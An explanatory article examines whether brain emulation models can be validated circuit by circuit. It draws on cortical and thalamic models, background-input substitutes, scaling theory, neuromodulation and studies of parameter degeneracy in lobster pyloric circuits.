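# Whether brain emulation fidelity can be validated component by component

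## What does it mean to validate part of a brain emulation?

A brain emulation is a computer model meant to reproduce a brain's internal causal dynamics and the behaviour they produce. Because brains are large, researchers might start by modelling one component, such as a circuit, a region or a slab of tissue, and compare it with the living original before modelling the next. The objection is that a circuit on its own lacks the signals it normally gets from the rest of the brain, so nobody can tell whether the model is right until it is part of a model of the whole brain. Whether this objection holds depends largely on what "right" and "on its own" mean.

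A neuron is a cell that holds a voltage across its outer membrane. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, the cell fires a spike, an electrical pulse about a millisecond long that runs down its output fibre. The fibre ends in synapses, junctions where the neuron releases a chemical that raises or lowers the voltage of the next cell. A connectome is a map of neurons and the synapses that connect them. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, octopamine and the neuropeptides, are chemicals that change how neurons and synapses respond, often across many cells at once. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025), a lay introduction to the field, gives neuron counts of 302 for the roundworm *C. elegans* and about 70 million for a mouse.

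A connectome alone does not determine a model's parameters. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) explain in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that electron microscopy, the usual way to map a connectome, shows little of the receptors, ion channels and transmitter types that set how strong a synapse is or how easily a cell fires. Modellers have to fit these parameters to recordings or infer them from anatomy. Quite different sets of parameters can produce the same output, which neuroscientists call degeneracy, so a good match to the output does not show that the model is correct inside.

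### Emulation and simulation

The difference between matching the output and matching the inside is also the difference between a simulation and an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, put it this way: a simulation mimics outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description. Their stricter version takes a little algebra. Suppose a system has an internal state s, receives an input x and produces an output y, in small steps of time:

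s(t+1) = f(x(t), s(t)) and y(t) = g(s(t))

A model has a state of its own and rules of its own. It simulates the system if, from a matching start and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if, in addition, its rule for updating the state is the same as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. (In ordinary speech any run of any model is a "simulation" too, and that looser use is hard to avoid.)

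Taken literally, this standard is too strict for brains. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences can grow until the model's behavior no longer matches the original's. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that the model's error stay below the brain's own noise. In practice, that noise is the variability an experimenter sees when repeating the same trial in the same animal.

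Zanichelli and colleagues use the same distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may copy the writer's style very well. But asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary model performs well only under the conditions it was fitted to, and the same concern applies to circuits, as discussed below.

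Nothing in the algebra requires the system to be a whole brain. Sandberg and Bostrom list a "partial emulation" among their milestones, with the retina, an invertebrate ganglion (a small cluster of neurons) and a circuit in the primary visual cortex as examples. Zanichelli and colleagues set a different sort of bar. They call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons, and they define a "minimal brain emulation" as one that reaches a certain level on several scales of biological detail. Schons, who led that work, gives lay readers much the same list:

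- a verified wiring diagram of all neurons
- diverse cell types, some of them not neurons
- connections that grow and disappear
- neurons modelled in several compartments
- interacting neuromodulator systems with feedback
- millisecond timing
- a virtual body

On these scales, a small circuit falls at the "pure simulation" end because of its size alone, however good it is. But that label doesn't determine whether anyone can check the circuit. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate, quantitative matter, so a model could meet the whole baseline and still be inaccurate.

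### Validation, verification and fidelity

Checking a model involves two jobs that are easy to run together. Gutzen, von Papen and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducible Neural Network Simulations*, take their terms from older work on computer simulation in general. Verification establishes that the software correctly computes the mathematical model. Validation compares the model's predictions with the real system, within the domain where someone intends to use it. If a programmer picks too long a time step, for instance, the simulated neurons may start to fire in step with one another for purely numerical reasons. That is a failure of verification, and the equations may be fine. The reverse also happens: flawless code can compute the wrong equations. (Usage is not uniform. The 2025 report discusses its benchmarks under the heading "Verification", although most of them would count as validation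 here.)

Gutzen and colleagues add two cautions that matter for components. Modellers cannot validate a model with the same data they used to fit its parameters, so a rigorous test needs a second data set. And no model can be absolutely valid, because models are simplifications by design. Validation can establish only a degree of credibility for particular features over a particular range of use, and using the model beyond that range requires new tests.

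Fidelity is the measured degree of match between model and original, and a fidelity score means little until someone specifies what the match is for. Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026), in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, point out that a model may fail to predict individual spike sequences and still get the behaviour of the population right. Even a model with detailed trajectories may get the population's behaviour wrong. Which model is adequate depends on the quantity one wants to explain.

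The score also depends on the level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels, from whole functional modules down to quantum interactions. Participants at their workshop roughly agreed that emulation would need a level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. A circuit model that is faithful at the level of spiking neurons may leave out something that matters at the chemical level.

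Validating a component also depends on the conditions, such as whether the animal is asleep or awake, hungry or fed, in the dark or watching a moving pattern. The argument about validating components separately is mostly about these conditions.

### What a test battery measures

*Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) lists the usual measures of network activity. The simplest is the firing rate, the number of spikes per second. Interspike intervals, the gaps between consecutive spikes, can distinguish a neuron that fires regularly from one that fires in bursts at the same rate. Correlations show which neurons tend to fire together and over what timescale. Other tests detect repeating spike patterns and synchrony, or measure how the network responds to outside stimuli.

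Validation should also compare responses to perturbation. An experimenter switches chosen neurons on or off, for example with light (optogenetics), and compares the effect in the tissue with the effect in the model. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that passive recordings often cannot determine a model's parameters uniquely, which is the degeneracy problem again. A perturbation can distinguish two models that look identical without it.

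Turning the measurements into a score is also difficult. In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, computational neuroscientist Alex Williams cites a review that found well over 30 methods for comparing the activity of neural populations, and these methods measure different things. An artificial network's activity may predict a brain recording very well while the recording predicts the network's activity poorly, so a high prediction score does not establish that the two are alike. Williams recommends reporting several measures because no single one is sufficient.

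Linssen and Koene, who also want cognitive and behavioural tests of the finished emulation, say that even a comprehensive battery of tests is "necessary, but not sufficient" for validation. There is no canonical set of tests or agreed pass mark, and nobody knows which tests are indispensable or redundant. Researchers cannot in general interpret spikes, so it is often unclear what a spike-based test is testing. The choice of tests therefore depends partly on which sources of evidence people trust. Another reason applies especially to components, and some notation makes it easier to see.

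### The component and its surroundings

Write the output of a component as

y = F(x, m, s)

Here x is the boundary input, meaning all the signals that arrive from neurons outside the component, m is the neuromodulators that reach it, and s is its internal state. F combines the two earlier rules, one for updating the state and one for reading out the output. This notation assumes that once x, m and s are fixed, the rest of the brain makes no further difference. Sandberg and Bostrom's whole programme rests on a similar assumption, that an emulator needs the component parts and their functional interactions but not an understanding of the whole. If that were false, it would be a problem for whole-brain emulation as well as component testing.

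A test measures a model's error over the conditions it happens to sample. What matters is the error over the conditions that the whole brain produces. If e(c) is the error in condition c, q(c) the share of the test spent in that condition and p(c) the share of the time the brain spends there, then

error in the test = Σ q(c) e(c)

error in the brain = Σ p(c) e(c)

Suppose a circuit model has an error of 2% when the animal is quiet and 30% when it is aroused and its neuromodulator levels have changed. An experimenter who tests the model only in the quiet state will report an error of 2%. If the animal is aroused half the time, the average error is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%, eight times the reported figure. Even if it is aroused only a tenth of the time, the average error is 4.8%.

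A thousand more quiet trials would measure the 2% error more precisely but would not reveal the 30% error. A second model that errs by 2% in both conditions would get the same score, so quiet trials can't show which model is better. The experimenter needs to test the aroused condition too, which requires knowing what values x and m take during arousal. It is much less obvious that it also requires a working model of the rest of the brain.

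The sums treat p(c) as fixed, which is fair in open loop, where the component's output has no effect on its later input. In a brain the loop is closed, so the output changes other regions, which then change the component's input. A faulty component could therefore push the brain into conditions that the original would rarely have met, which would change p(c).

### Three meanings of "isolated"

People use the word "isolated" for situations that have rather little in common.

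Isolating a component can mean cutting a slice of tissue from a brain, keeping it alive in a dish and recording from it. F is then the real tissue's own function, but the fibres that carried x are severed, m is whatever the bath contains, and s may drift from normal. Much of what modellers know about single cells comes from such work. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the patch clamp, a glass pipette sealed onto a cell's membrane, is the gold standard for fitting synapse models and that it is mostly confined to slices and cultures. So a component model's parameters may already carry the effects of isolation before anyone runs the model.

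It can also mean a model that runs without its surroundings. Here F is the modeller's approximation, x is zero or a simple substitute such as random spikes, and m is constant or missing. This is an isolated test in the plain sense, and the objection to component testing is most convincing here.

It can also mean a model that runs by itself on recorded inputs. The experimenter records x, and as much of m as possible, in a living animal, feeds the recording to the model and compares the model's output with what the real circuit did at the time. This is one form of in-place test, because the component runs under conditions that a whole brain produced, even though the computer simulates no other part of that brain. Its weakness is that the recordings are incomplete. Zanichelli and colleagues reported that, as of September 2025, no method had captured single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons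 in any animal's brain at once, and that measurements of neuromodulators were sparser still.

This problem is worse for some components than for others. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that heavily studied systems such as cortical columns and the hippocampus might be very hard to emulate because their inputs and outputs are poorly characterised. They thought the retina was more promising, followed by the next stages of the visual pathway, since each of those would receive fairly well-defined input from the stage before it.

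### The argument, step by step

With these distinctions in hand, the case against validating components separately looks like this:

1. In a living brain a circuit receives boundary inputs and neuromodulators and takes part in activity that spans the whole brain. A circuit modelled alone has none of these.
2. What the circuit does depends on them, so its behaviour alone differs from its behaviour in place.
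3. A test of the circuit alone therefore cannot establish its fidelity in the brain.
4. Only the rest of the brain can supply the missing conditions, so modellers must join components into a whole before they have fully validated each one. (Call this early integration.)
5. Component-first ordering, the proposal to build and validate isolated circuits before running any integrated brain, which some favour because a lone circuit seems less likely to suffer, is therefore infeasible.

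The first step is close to a truism, since neuroscientists know that they are studying parts of the brain in isolation. *Modular-integrative modeling* (Senden, van Albada and colleagues, 2023) describes the focus on isolated structures as a way of coping with the brain's immense complexity.

The conclusion "cannot establish its fidelity" follows if the model runs on silence or random noise. If the model runs on recorded inputs, the conclusion follows only if the recordings leave out something important, which will be true of some circuits and perhaps not of others. The case for early integration also assumes that "the rest of the brain" has to be modelled, but an experimenter may be able to use conditions from a living brain instead.

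The conclusion about ordering depends heavily on what "validated" means. If it means complete and final validation, no component will ever pass, but by the standard of Gutzen and colleagues no whole-brain model will pass either. If it means credible for a stated use over a stated range, components can plausibly gain some of that credibility early. Randal Koene, a long-standing advocate of emulation, seems to have had a modest role of this kind in mind in *Randal A Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Koene expected researchers to study proteins and molecules thoroughly in representative components to learn how measurable quantities relate to the parameters an emulation needs. Such work is valuable even if the components are never fully validated.

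The remaining claim is that a circuit behaves differently without its surroundings. This is almost certainly true, but the argument works only if the difference is large in the quantities that matter. If removing a circuit's outside inputs shifts its firing rates by 3%, that is a much smaller problem than if the circuit falls silent or goes into seizure.

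## What happens to a model circuit when its outside inputs are missing?

When Isbister, Ecker and colleagues first ran one of the largest detailed models of cortex, none of its neurons fired. The model, described in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (2026), has 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses. It represents a young rat's somatosensory cortex, the part of the brain's outer sheet that handles touch. The researchers had fitted the neurons and synapses to laboratory recordings, but a piece of cortex gets most of its excitation from outside itself, and the model lacked that input.

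The team then replaced the missing input with an invented one, and the model became active. Modellers commonly do this when they simulate a component without its surroundings. But an invented input strong enough to activate a circuit may also hide the circuit's errors.

### How much of the input comes from outside

Anatomists can trace how far neurons send their output fibres and work out how many of the synapses at a given spot come from nearby cells. In *The Fractions of Short- and Long-Range Connections in the Visual Cortex* (2009), Stepanyants, Martinez and colleagues estimated that in the cat, 92% of the excitatory synapses near the axis of a column of tissue 200 micrometres across come from neurons outside the column. For a column 800 micrometres across, they estimated 76%. Modelling sixteen times as much tissue therefore raises the share of these synapses that come from inside the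 column only from 8% to 24%.

Isbister and colleagues made a comparable estimate for their rat model, using a map of long-range connections in the mouse. The full model lacks about twice as many synapses as it contains. An average neuron in it has roughly 3,100 synapses and lacks another 6,000 or so. Most of their experiments used a smaller piece, seven neighbouring columns with about 210,000 neurons, where the missing synapses outnumber the internal ones by about seven to one. These rough figures suggest that making a component bigger reduces the share of missing inputs only slowly, since the full model has twenty times as many neurons as the seven-column piece and still lacks most of its inputs.

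In *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (2015), Markram and colleagues at the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne described its even smaller predecessor, a single column of about 31,000 neurons. They too had to push the neurons towards threshold artificially, and they found that a modest change in the calcium around the cells could switch the column from synchronised to irregular firing. The column's behaviour therefore depended on conditions that its builders had to choose.

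### Fitting the parts, then leaving them alone

The later model is built from the bottom up. Each neuron is a branching tree of compartments with ion channels in its membrane. A search algorithm adjusted the channel densities until the model cell responded to injected current much as real cells had in a dish. The team discarded model cells whose electrical features fell more than two standard deviations from the experimental average.

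For synapses, they imitated a laboratory procedure called paired recording. They picked 50 connected pairs of model neurons, made one neuron in each pair fire, and measured the small voltage change in the other, 35 times per pair. Then they adjusted the synapse's strength and its supply of transmitter packets until the average size and variability of the response matched the laboratory values.

The sizes agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.99 across 27 kinds of connection. This mostly confirms that the fitting procedure worked, because Isbister and colleagues validated the model against the same data they had used to set its parameters. They reused the data because paired recordings are scarce, but Gutzen and colleagues warn against this practice. Variability, which is harder to fit, reached a correlation of only 0.63 across ten kinds of connection.

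This model is useful for the question of component testing because once the team had set a parameter at one biological level, they did not adjust it again at a higher one. For example, if a synapse produced a response of the right size between two cells, they kept its strength fixed even if the network then behaved incorrectly. They call this the "compartmentalization" of parameters, and they reason that a connection valid between two cells should also make a valid contribution to the population.

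Under this rule, only ten free parameters remained for producing lifelike network activity. Nine set the strength of the outside input to nine populations of neurons (excitatory and inhibitory cells, separated by layer), and the tenth set how noisy that input was. That is very few for a model with billions of synapses, and it greatly limits how far the model can be adjusted to produce a desired result.

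The team made an exception for the synapses from one part of the thalamus, which relays sensory signals, onto excitatory cells in layer 5. They had no direct measurement for these synapses, and in such cases they usually averaged the values from similar connections. Here they used the larger value instead, because of the firing rates they later saw in the network. This is only one pathway among many, but the rule is meant to prevent this kind of backward adjustment.

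Isbister and colleagues contrast their approach with that of Billeh and colleagues (2020), who built a large model of mouse visual cortex and adjusted the strengths of its internal connections until the firing rates matched recordings. That model delivers its outside input more realistically, through synapses on the dendrites (the branches that receive signals). But because the internal connections were adjusted to match the firing rates, those rates can't also be used to test the connections.

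### A random stand-in for the rest of the brain

Isbister and colleagues replaced the missing synapses with a fluctuating conductance at each cell's body. Conductance here measures how easily excitatory current flows into the cell. It follows what mathematicians call an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process:

dg/dt = −(g − g₀)/τ + √D χ(t)

In this equation, g is the conductance and g₀ is its average. The first term pulls g back towards the average over a typical time τ. The second term pushes g up or down at random, where χ(t) is white noise and D is the strength of that noise. If D = 2σ²/τ, g has a standard deviation of σ. With an average of 20 units and σ of 8, for example, g spends about two-thirds of its time between 12 and 28. It changes gradually, rather like the summed effect of thousands of unrelated synapses.

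The stand-in is much simpler than the inputs it replaces. It arrives at the cell body, although most real synapses are on the dendrites, and it is purely excitatory. Each cell also receives independent noise, whereas real inputs from another region tend to rise and fall together. A reviewer raised this point, and Isbister and colleagues agreed in their reply that correlated inputs would be more realistic. They predicted that such inputs would make the model's spontaneous activity more correlated at the low firing rates where its responses look most lifelike.

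Choosing the amount of noise was difficult too. When the team gave every neuron the same relative amount, some populations became very active while others stayed silent, or the whole network fired in bursts. So they tuned each population separately. They first disconnected the neurons from one another and measured how fast each population fired at a given noise level. Then they reconnected the network, measured how far the rates had shifted, corrected the noise and tried again. Five rounds of ten short simulations were enough to reach the target firing rates.

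Electrodes placed outside cells tend to pick up the larger and busier neurons, so they overstate the average firing rate by an unknown amount. The team therefore set each population's target firing rate to the same fraction of its recorded rate, and tried ten fractions from 0.1 to 1. They also varied the calcium concentration and the noisiness of the input. Almost all of these settings gave stable spontaneous activity, and only the most strongly synchronised one produced network-wide bursts.

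### How well the model did

Realistic spontaneous firing rates are weak evidence of fidelity, since the noise had been tuned to produce them. The circuit's response to a stimulus is a better test. Isbister and colleagues activated a fraction of the model's fibres from the thalamus, using spike times drawn from recordings made while an experimenter flicked rats' whiskers, and compared each layer's response with the response in living cortex.

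Of the 72 combinations of calcium level, noisiness, target firing rate and share of fibres activated that were tested, 21 passed the first criteria. These required a response to peak no more than 10 milliseconds later than in the animal, die away on roughly the right schedule, and not rise again afterwards. The timing limits only excluded late responses, so a response that came too early would not have failed. But the 21 settings cluster in one region of the parameter space, with the best match near the middle, which makes a chance match unlikely.

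Within that region, the model got several things right. In most layers the inhibitory cells responded before the excitatory ones, as they do in the animal, and the response stayed within about 600 micrometres of the stimulated spot. Response sizes relative to background were also close to the animal's for many settings. The best settings had target rates 0.1 to 0.5 times the recorded rates. That range fits earlier estimates of how much electrode recordings overstate the rates, though one of those estimates comes from the same model and so is not independent.

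Isbister and colleagues also list where the model departs from biology:

- Inhibitory cells in layer 4 responded too slowly.
- Excitatory responses were slightly too strong in layers 2 and 3 and slightly too weak in layers 4 and 5.
- One class of inhibitory neuron responded weakly and unreliably.
- In an imitation of a visual experiment, another class of inhibitory neuron showed no robust tuning to contrast, although the original experiment had found some.
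- The model has no glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and no gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between neurons.

The test data are also a weakness, because the model represents the parts of somatosensory cortex that do not serve the whiskers, yet most of the comparisons use whisker responses. Isbister and colleagues conceded this to a reviewer and said they knew of no similar data for the regions it models. Another reviewer remarked that response timing probably depends mostly on distance and the number of synapses along the way. If so, many different circuits would pass a timing test, including some with quite inaccurate internal connections.

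Besides checking timing, the team simulated experiments that interfere with the circuit. In living mice, silencing the excitatory cells of layer 4 with light weakens the response in the layers above, and the same happened in the model. The team then cut only the model's connections from layer 4 to the upper layers and left the cells active, which could not be done in the laboratory. The result was almost identical, which suggests that the effect travels directly and not through inhibitory cells. Tests like this check the model's internal wiring more stringently than comparing firing rates does.

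In a slice of mouse cortex, driving ten excitatory cells was enough to produce a readable signal in nearby inhibitory cells. Isbister and colleagues repeated the experiment in the model with background noise on and calcium at the level of a living brain. Driving ten cells then produced almost no signal, though driving a thousand produced a clear one. They had also changed the stimulus somewhat, so this doesn't establish that the model needs a hundred times as many cells. Still, a result from isolated tissue need not hold in a circuit receiving constant background input, even when the cells and wiring are much the same.

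### What a fitted input can hide

Suppose a population's firing rate depends on its total drive, and that in the real brain 40 units of drive come from inside the circuit and 60 from outside. A modeller makes the internal connections 20% too weak, so they supply only 32 units. During calibration, the modeller raises the outside input to 68, which brings the total back to 100, and the model's firing rate matches the real one. The error shows only when the balance between internal and outside drive changes. If a stimulus doubles the internal drive, for example, the real circuit gets 80 + 60 = 140 units and the model gets 64 + 68 = 132.

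Isbister and colleagues in effect ran a full-scale version of this example. They built a second wiring diagram for the same cortex, using electron microscopy findings about which cells inhibitory neurons prefer to target. The old noise settings then no longer gave the right firing rates, but refitting the synapses and the noise returned the rates to their targets. Two circuits with different inhibitory wiring, each with its own fitted noise, therefore had the same average activity, though at most one of them can be an accurate map of the rat's cortex.

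The two versions did differ when stimulated. With the new wiring, responses grew in the upper layers, shrank slightly in the deep ones, and came later in every layer. Two classes of inhibitory cell also showed a strong dip in voltage late in the response, which was absent in the original version. The substitute input therefore hid the difference in wiring when the circuit was at rest, but not when it was stimulated. This is an argument against validating a component on its resting activity, and some reason to think that stimulating it is more informative.

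There is also evidence that the noise partly stands in for the missing outside inputs. For each population, the team estimated how many synapses the average neuron was missing by calculating the expected total from the typical density of synapses along a dendrite, then subtracting the synapses already in the model. Populations missing more synapses needed more noise, and the correlation was strong even though the calibration had not used these estimates. There would be little reason to expect this correlation if the noise were only compensating for random mistakes inside the circuit.

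The check doesn't distinguish missing outside synapses from missing local ones, because it counts any synapse the model doesn't contain as missing. If the builders had wrongly left out some *local* connections, those would also appear in the total, the noise would make up for them, and the correlation would look just as good. The correlation therefore supports the claim that the noise replaces absent excitation, but not that all of this excitation should come from outside the circuit.

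### Making the piece larger or smaller

The full model tests the noise that replaces missing inputs more directly, because its neurons supply some of those inputs themselves. Expanding from seven columns to all eight regions gave each neuron an average of about 45% more synapses from within the model. Isbister and colleagues kept the noise settings from the seven columns and looked at what changed.

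In some areas, very little changed. Firing rates stayed on target, and neighbouring cells were only slightly more correlated than before. In other areas, the rates rose above target and the local correlations came close to their maximum, mainly because of brief packets of activity in layer 6. The areas that changed most were in or next to a group of strongly interconnected locations. Input seems to behave much like independent noise when it comes from scattered, unrelated places, but not when it comes from a tightly linked network.

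At one setting, a target of 0.3 of the recorded rates, the full model went into network-wide bursts. The team had used this target for their more elaborate experiments on seven columns, where it gave some of the most lifelike results. They read the bursting as a prediction that this part of cortex cannot sustain higher rates. But the neurons in the full model were receiving new synapses as well as the noise that had been substituting for them, so some of the excitation was probably counted twice. In that case the bursts resulted more from how the outside inputs were handled than from the circuit itself. Anyone who joins tested components has to remove each substitute input as the real one is added, and would have to redo the calibration at every step.

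Responses to a stimulus carried over better from the seven-column piece to the full model. In the stimulated region, the full model responded much as the seven-column piece did, with similar delays and decay. It also showed weaker secondary responses at distant sites, which a small piece cannot have. In the assessment published with *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, the editors call the results solid but add that a much smaller portion of the model would probably have produced them. That is a fair criticism of the project's scale, but it is fairly good news for component testing, since about 5% of the neurons were enough for most of what the team wanted to measure.

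There is a theoretical limit to how far this can go. Van Albada, Helias and Diesmann (2015) worked it out in *Scalability of Asynchronous Networks Is Limited by One-to-One Mapping between Effective Connectivity and Correlations*. Suppose each neuron receives K synapses from within the network, each of strength J, from cells firing at rate ν. Then, leaving out constants,

average input from the network ∝ K J ν

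variance of that input ∝ K J² ν

influence of one population on another ∝ K J

The last quantity, the effective connectivity, determines how the neurons' activity is correlated over time. Van Albada and colleagues proved that, apart from some special cases, a given pattern of correlations also corresponds to only one effective connectivity. A modeller who wants to keep the correlations must therefore keep K J the same.

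Suppose a modeller cuts the number of synapses to a fraction κ of the original. To keep K J fixed, the remaining synapses have to become stronger by a factor of 1/κ. That preserves the average input but raises the variance to K J² ν/κ. Firing rates depend on the variance too, so the modeller has to remove the excess by making the outside input less noisy. This works only until the outside input has no noise left to remove. If half of the variance originally came from outside, the network can shrink to no less than half its synapses. If three-quarters came from outside, the limit is a quarter.

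A popular alternative is to strengthen the synapses by only 1/√κ and add a constant current. This preserves the average and variance of the input, and therefore the firing rates. But K J is multiplied by √κ, so a network with a quarter of its synapses has half the effective connectivity it should have, and its correlations change. The change can be drastic, because altering the effective connectivity can make a stable network oscillate or stop oscillations that should occur.

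The limit is even tighter for the rat model, because the no-refitting rule forbids strengthening the remaining synapses. When the builders cut out a piece, the number of inputs per neuron (K) falls, synaptic strength (J) stays the same, and the loops that ran out through neighbouring tissue and back are lost. Independent noise can restore the firing rates but generally not the correlations. The theorem covers networks that fire irregularly and without much synchrony, as waking cortex usually does. A small model may still be adequate if the correlations don't matter for its purpose. The theorem also doesn't rule out driving a piece with activity recorded from a living brain, which already contains correlations.

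### When a simple background is enough

Some circuits do well with a constant input, which is even simpler than random noise. Hass, Hertäg and Durstewitz (2016), in *A Detailed Data-Driven Network Model of Prefrontal Cortex Reproduces Key Features*, simulated a column of 1,000 neurons from rodent prefrontal cortex. They replaced all input from outside the column with a constant current of 250 picoamperes into each excitatory cell and 200 into each inhibitory one. This input doesn't fluctuate, so the circuit had to generate all the irregularity in its activity. The two currents were the only parameters they did not take directly from data, and they chose plausible values by simulating how much current a larger network of the same design would supply.

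The model's activity resembled recordings from living animals in several respects, including how irregularly cells fired, how weakly pairs of cells were correlated and how much the cells' voltages fluctuated. Hass and colleagues describe the two as statistically indistinguishable, but this is weak evidence of a match because each comparison had only about 30 points. Their test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The gaps for the spiking measures were 0.23 to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, which isn't significant with so few points. With a larger sample, the test might well have detected a difference between the model and the animals.

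Even so, the result is a counterexample to the idea that an isolated circuit must behave abnormally. It also makes the rat model harder to interpret. One team assumed steady outside input and the other assumed noisy input, yet both got lifelike resting activity. The models cover different regions and use different kinds of neuron, so each assumption could be adequate for its own model. But resting activity evidently reveals little about a circuit's real input.

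Background input strongly affects how a model of the thalamus behaves. *Thalamic control of sensory processing and spindles* (Iavarone, Simko and colleagues, 2023) describes a model of about 14,000 neurons of the mouse thalamus and the layer of inhibitory cells that surrounds it. With steady background spikes from simulated cortical fibres, the cells fired irregularly, mostly in single spikes, as in a quietly awake animal. The team then switched off the cortical input for half a second, and the inhibitory cells' voltages dropped sharply. When the input came back, the cells fired mainly in bursts, and the circuit produced rhythms that waxed and waned like sleep spindles.

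The restored input x was as strong as it had been during waking, but the circuit's internal state s had not returned to its waking value, so the output was different. Testing the model at each input level separately would therefore not be enough, because the response depends on the order of the levels.

Rimehaug, Stasik and colleagues (2023) found a case where a generic background could not replace a circuit's missing outside inputs. In *Uncovering Circuit Mechanisms of Current Sinks and Sources with Biophysical Simulations of Primary Visual Cortex*, they compared a model of more than 50,000 neurons from mouse visual cortex with recordings, using both spikes, the usual measure, and current source density. Current source density is a map of where electric current enters and leaves the cells at each depth of the cortex, which researchers calculate from voltages along a probe.

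The two measures were largely independent. The team could alter the firing rates with little effect on the map of currents by changing the strengths of synapses, and could alter the map with little effect on the firing rates by moving synapses to different places on the dendrites. A model can therefore pass a test of its spikes while its synapses are in the wrong places. If a stand-in for the missing inputs injects everything at the cell body, the map of currents is almost useless as a second check.

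The map also showed that signals from the thalamus and connections within the circuit accounted for the early part of the response to a visual stimulus, while the later part depended heavily on feedback from other areas of cortex. Those areas respond to the stimulus themselves, and background noise with fixed statistics can't replace their feedback because the noise carries no information about when the stimulus came.

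The rat model shows a similar division in time. Ecker, Egas Santander and colleagues (2024), in *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity*, ran the seven-column piece with ten patterns of thalamic input and looked for groups of neurons that fired together. Wiring from the main sensory part of the thalamus accounted for up to 30% of the uncertainty about whether a neuron belonged to a given group, and local wiring for up to 22%. Groups that became active early in a response depended more on the thalamus, and later groups more on the local circuit.

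In the first few tens of milliseconds, an isolated circuit model's response depends largely on the thalamic spikes that the experimenter fed in, so a good match with the real circuit is relatively weak evidence about the model's internal wiring. The later response would be a better test of that wiring, but by then, at least in the visual cortex, the real circuit has begun to receive feedback that the isolated model lacks.

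## How far does neuromodulation change what a circuit does?

When modellers replace a circuit's missing inputs with background noise, they replace only the excitation. The rest of the brain also supplies neuromodulators, which alter the circuit's own neurons and synapses, and extra current reproduces these effects poorly. A model with accurate wiring and realistic inputs may still behave wrongly if its neuromodulation is wrong.

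A simplified equation for a neuron's voltage V shows where modulators act:

C dV/dt = −Σ gᵢ (V − Eᵢ) − Σ wⱼ (V − Eⱼ)

C measures how much charge the membrane stores. Each g is the conductance of one type of ion channel, each w is the conductance of one group of synapses, and each E is the voltage towards which that current pulls the cell. An ordinary input signal opens some synapses for a few milliseconds. A modulator instead changes the size of the g's and w's, or how quickly the channels open, often for seconds or hours. In the simplest version,

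gᵢ(m) = gᵢ (1 + aᵢ m)

where m is the amount of modulator on a scale from 0 to 1. If aᵢ is 0.5, a full dose raises that conductance by half, and if it is −0.5, a full dose halves it. These numbers differ between cell types because cells carry different receptors, so the same chemical can excite one neuron and quieten its neighbour.

### One wiring diagram, several circuits

In *Beyond the connectome* (2012), the neurobiologist Cori Bargmann argued that wiring diagrams are incomplete because modulators and sensory context change which neurons take part in a circuit. Eve Marder, who studies the nervous systems of crabs and lobsters, came to much the same view in *Neuromodulation of neuronal circuits* (2012). She describes the connectome as a "minimal structure" from which the modulators present at a given time make a working circuit.

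Marder's main example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of 26 to 30 neurons that drives the foregut muscles of crabs and lobsters. It produces a fast pyloric rhythm, which filters food, and a slower gastric mill rhythm, which chews it and runs only under some conditions. Modulators can make a neuron take part in one rhythm or the other. *Dopamine*, a review of movement circuits, reports that dopamine alone changes at least four kinds of ion current in the pyloric circuit, the strength and timing of synapses, and the place on the axon where spikes begin.

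Some modulators reach the ganglion through the blood, and others through a nerve from neighbouring ganglia. When an experimenter blocks that nerve, the pyloric rhythm usually slows and often stops. Adding a suitable modulator to the dish can restart it without changing the wiring. A modeller who compared a model with the unmodulated ganglion might therefore be checking it against a nearly silent circuit. Some circuits in other animals, however, keep working when cut out.

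### Twenty million versions of one rhythm

Suppose the modulators are present and the model's rhythm matches the animal's. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) investigated how much such a match reveals about the underlying circuit. They reduced the pyloric circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. Each neuron had five or six versions, and each synapse had five or six possible strengths, from zero to strong enough to hold the receiving cell's voltage fixed. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

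About 20% of the circuits fired in the right order. For a stricter test, Prinz and colleagues took recordings from 99 lobsters and measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst. A circuit passed if every feature fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. The 452,516 circuits that passed were 2.2% of the total and included all 150 possible combinations of the three neurons.

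The team then picked three of the passing circuits, one fast, one medium and one slow, and for each looked for others that differed from it by less than 10% on all 15 features. They found groups of 534, 633 and 207 circuits. Even within these groups, most synapses varied over the whole functional range. Requiring a match this close excludes all but about one in 32,000 of the original circuits, but still leaves hundreds with very different internal properties.

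The rhythm did constrain some parameters. The synapse from the LP neuron to the PY neuron was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the passing circuits, and it is also weak in real lobsters. The fast, medium and slow groups also needed different pacemaker neurons. So a test in one state can identify a parameter if the output depends heavily on it.

In these simulations, Prinz and colleagues used only model neurons that behaved like real ones isolated from the rest of the pyloric circuit. Yet four-fifths of the circuits built from these neurons didn't produce the right firing order. Whether a synapse strength was suitable depended on the neurons and the other synapses, so nobody could have validated it by itself.

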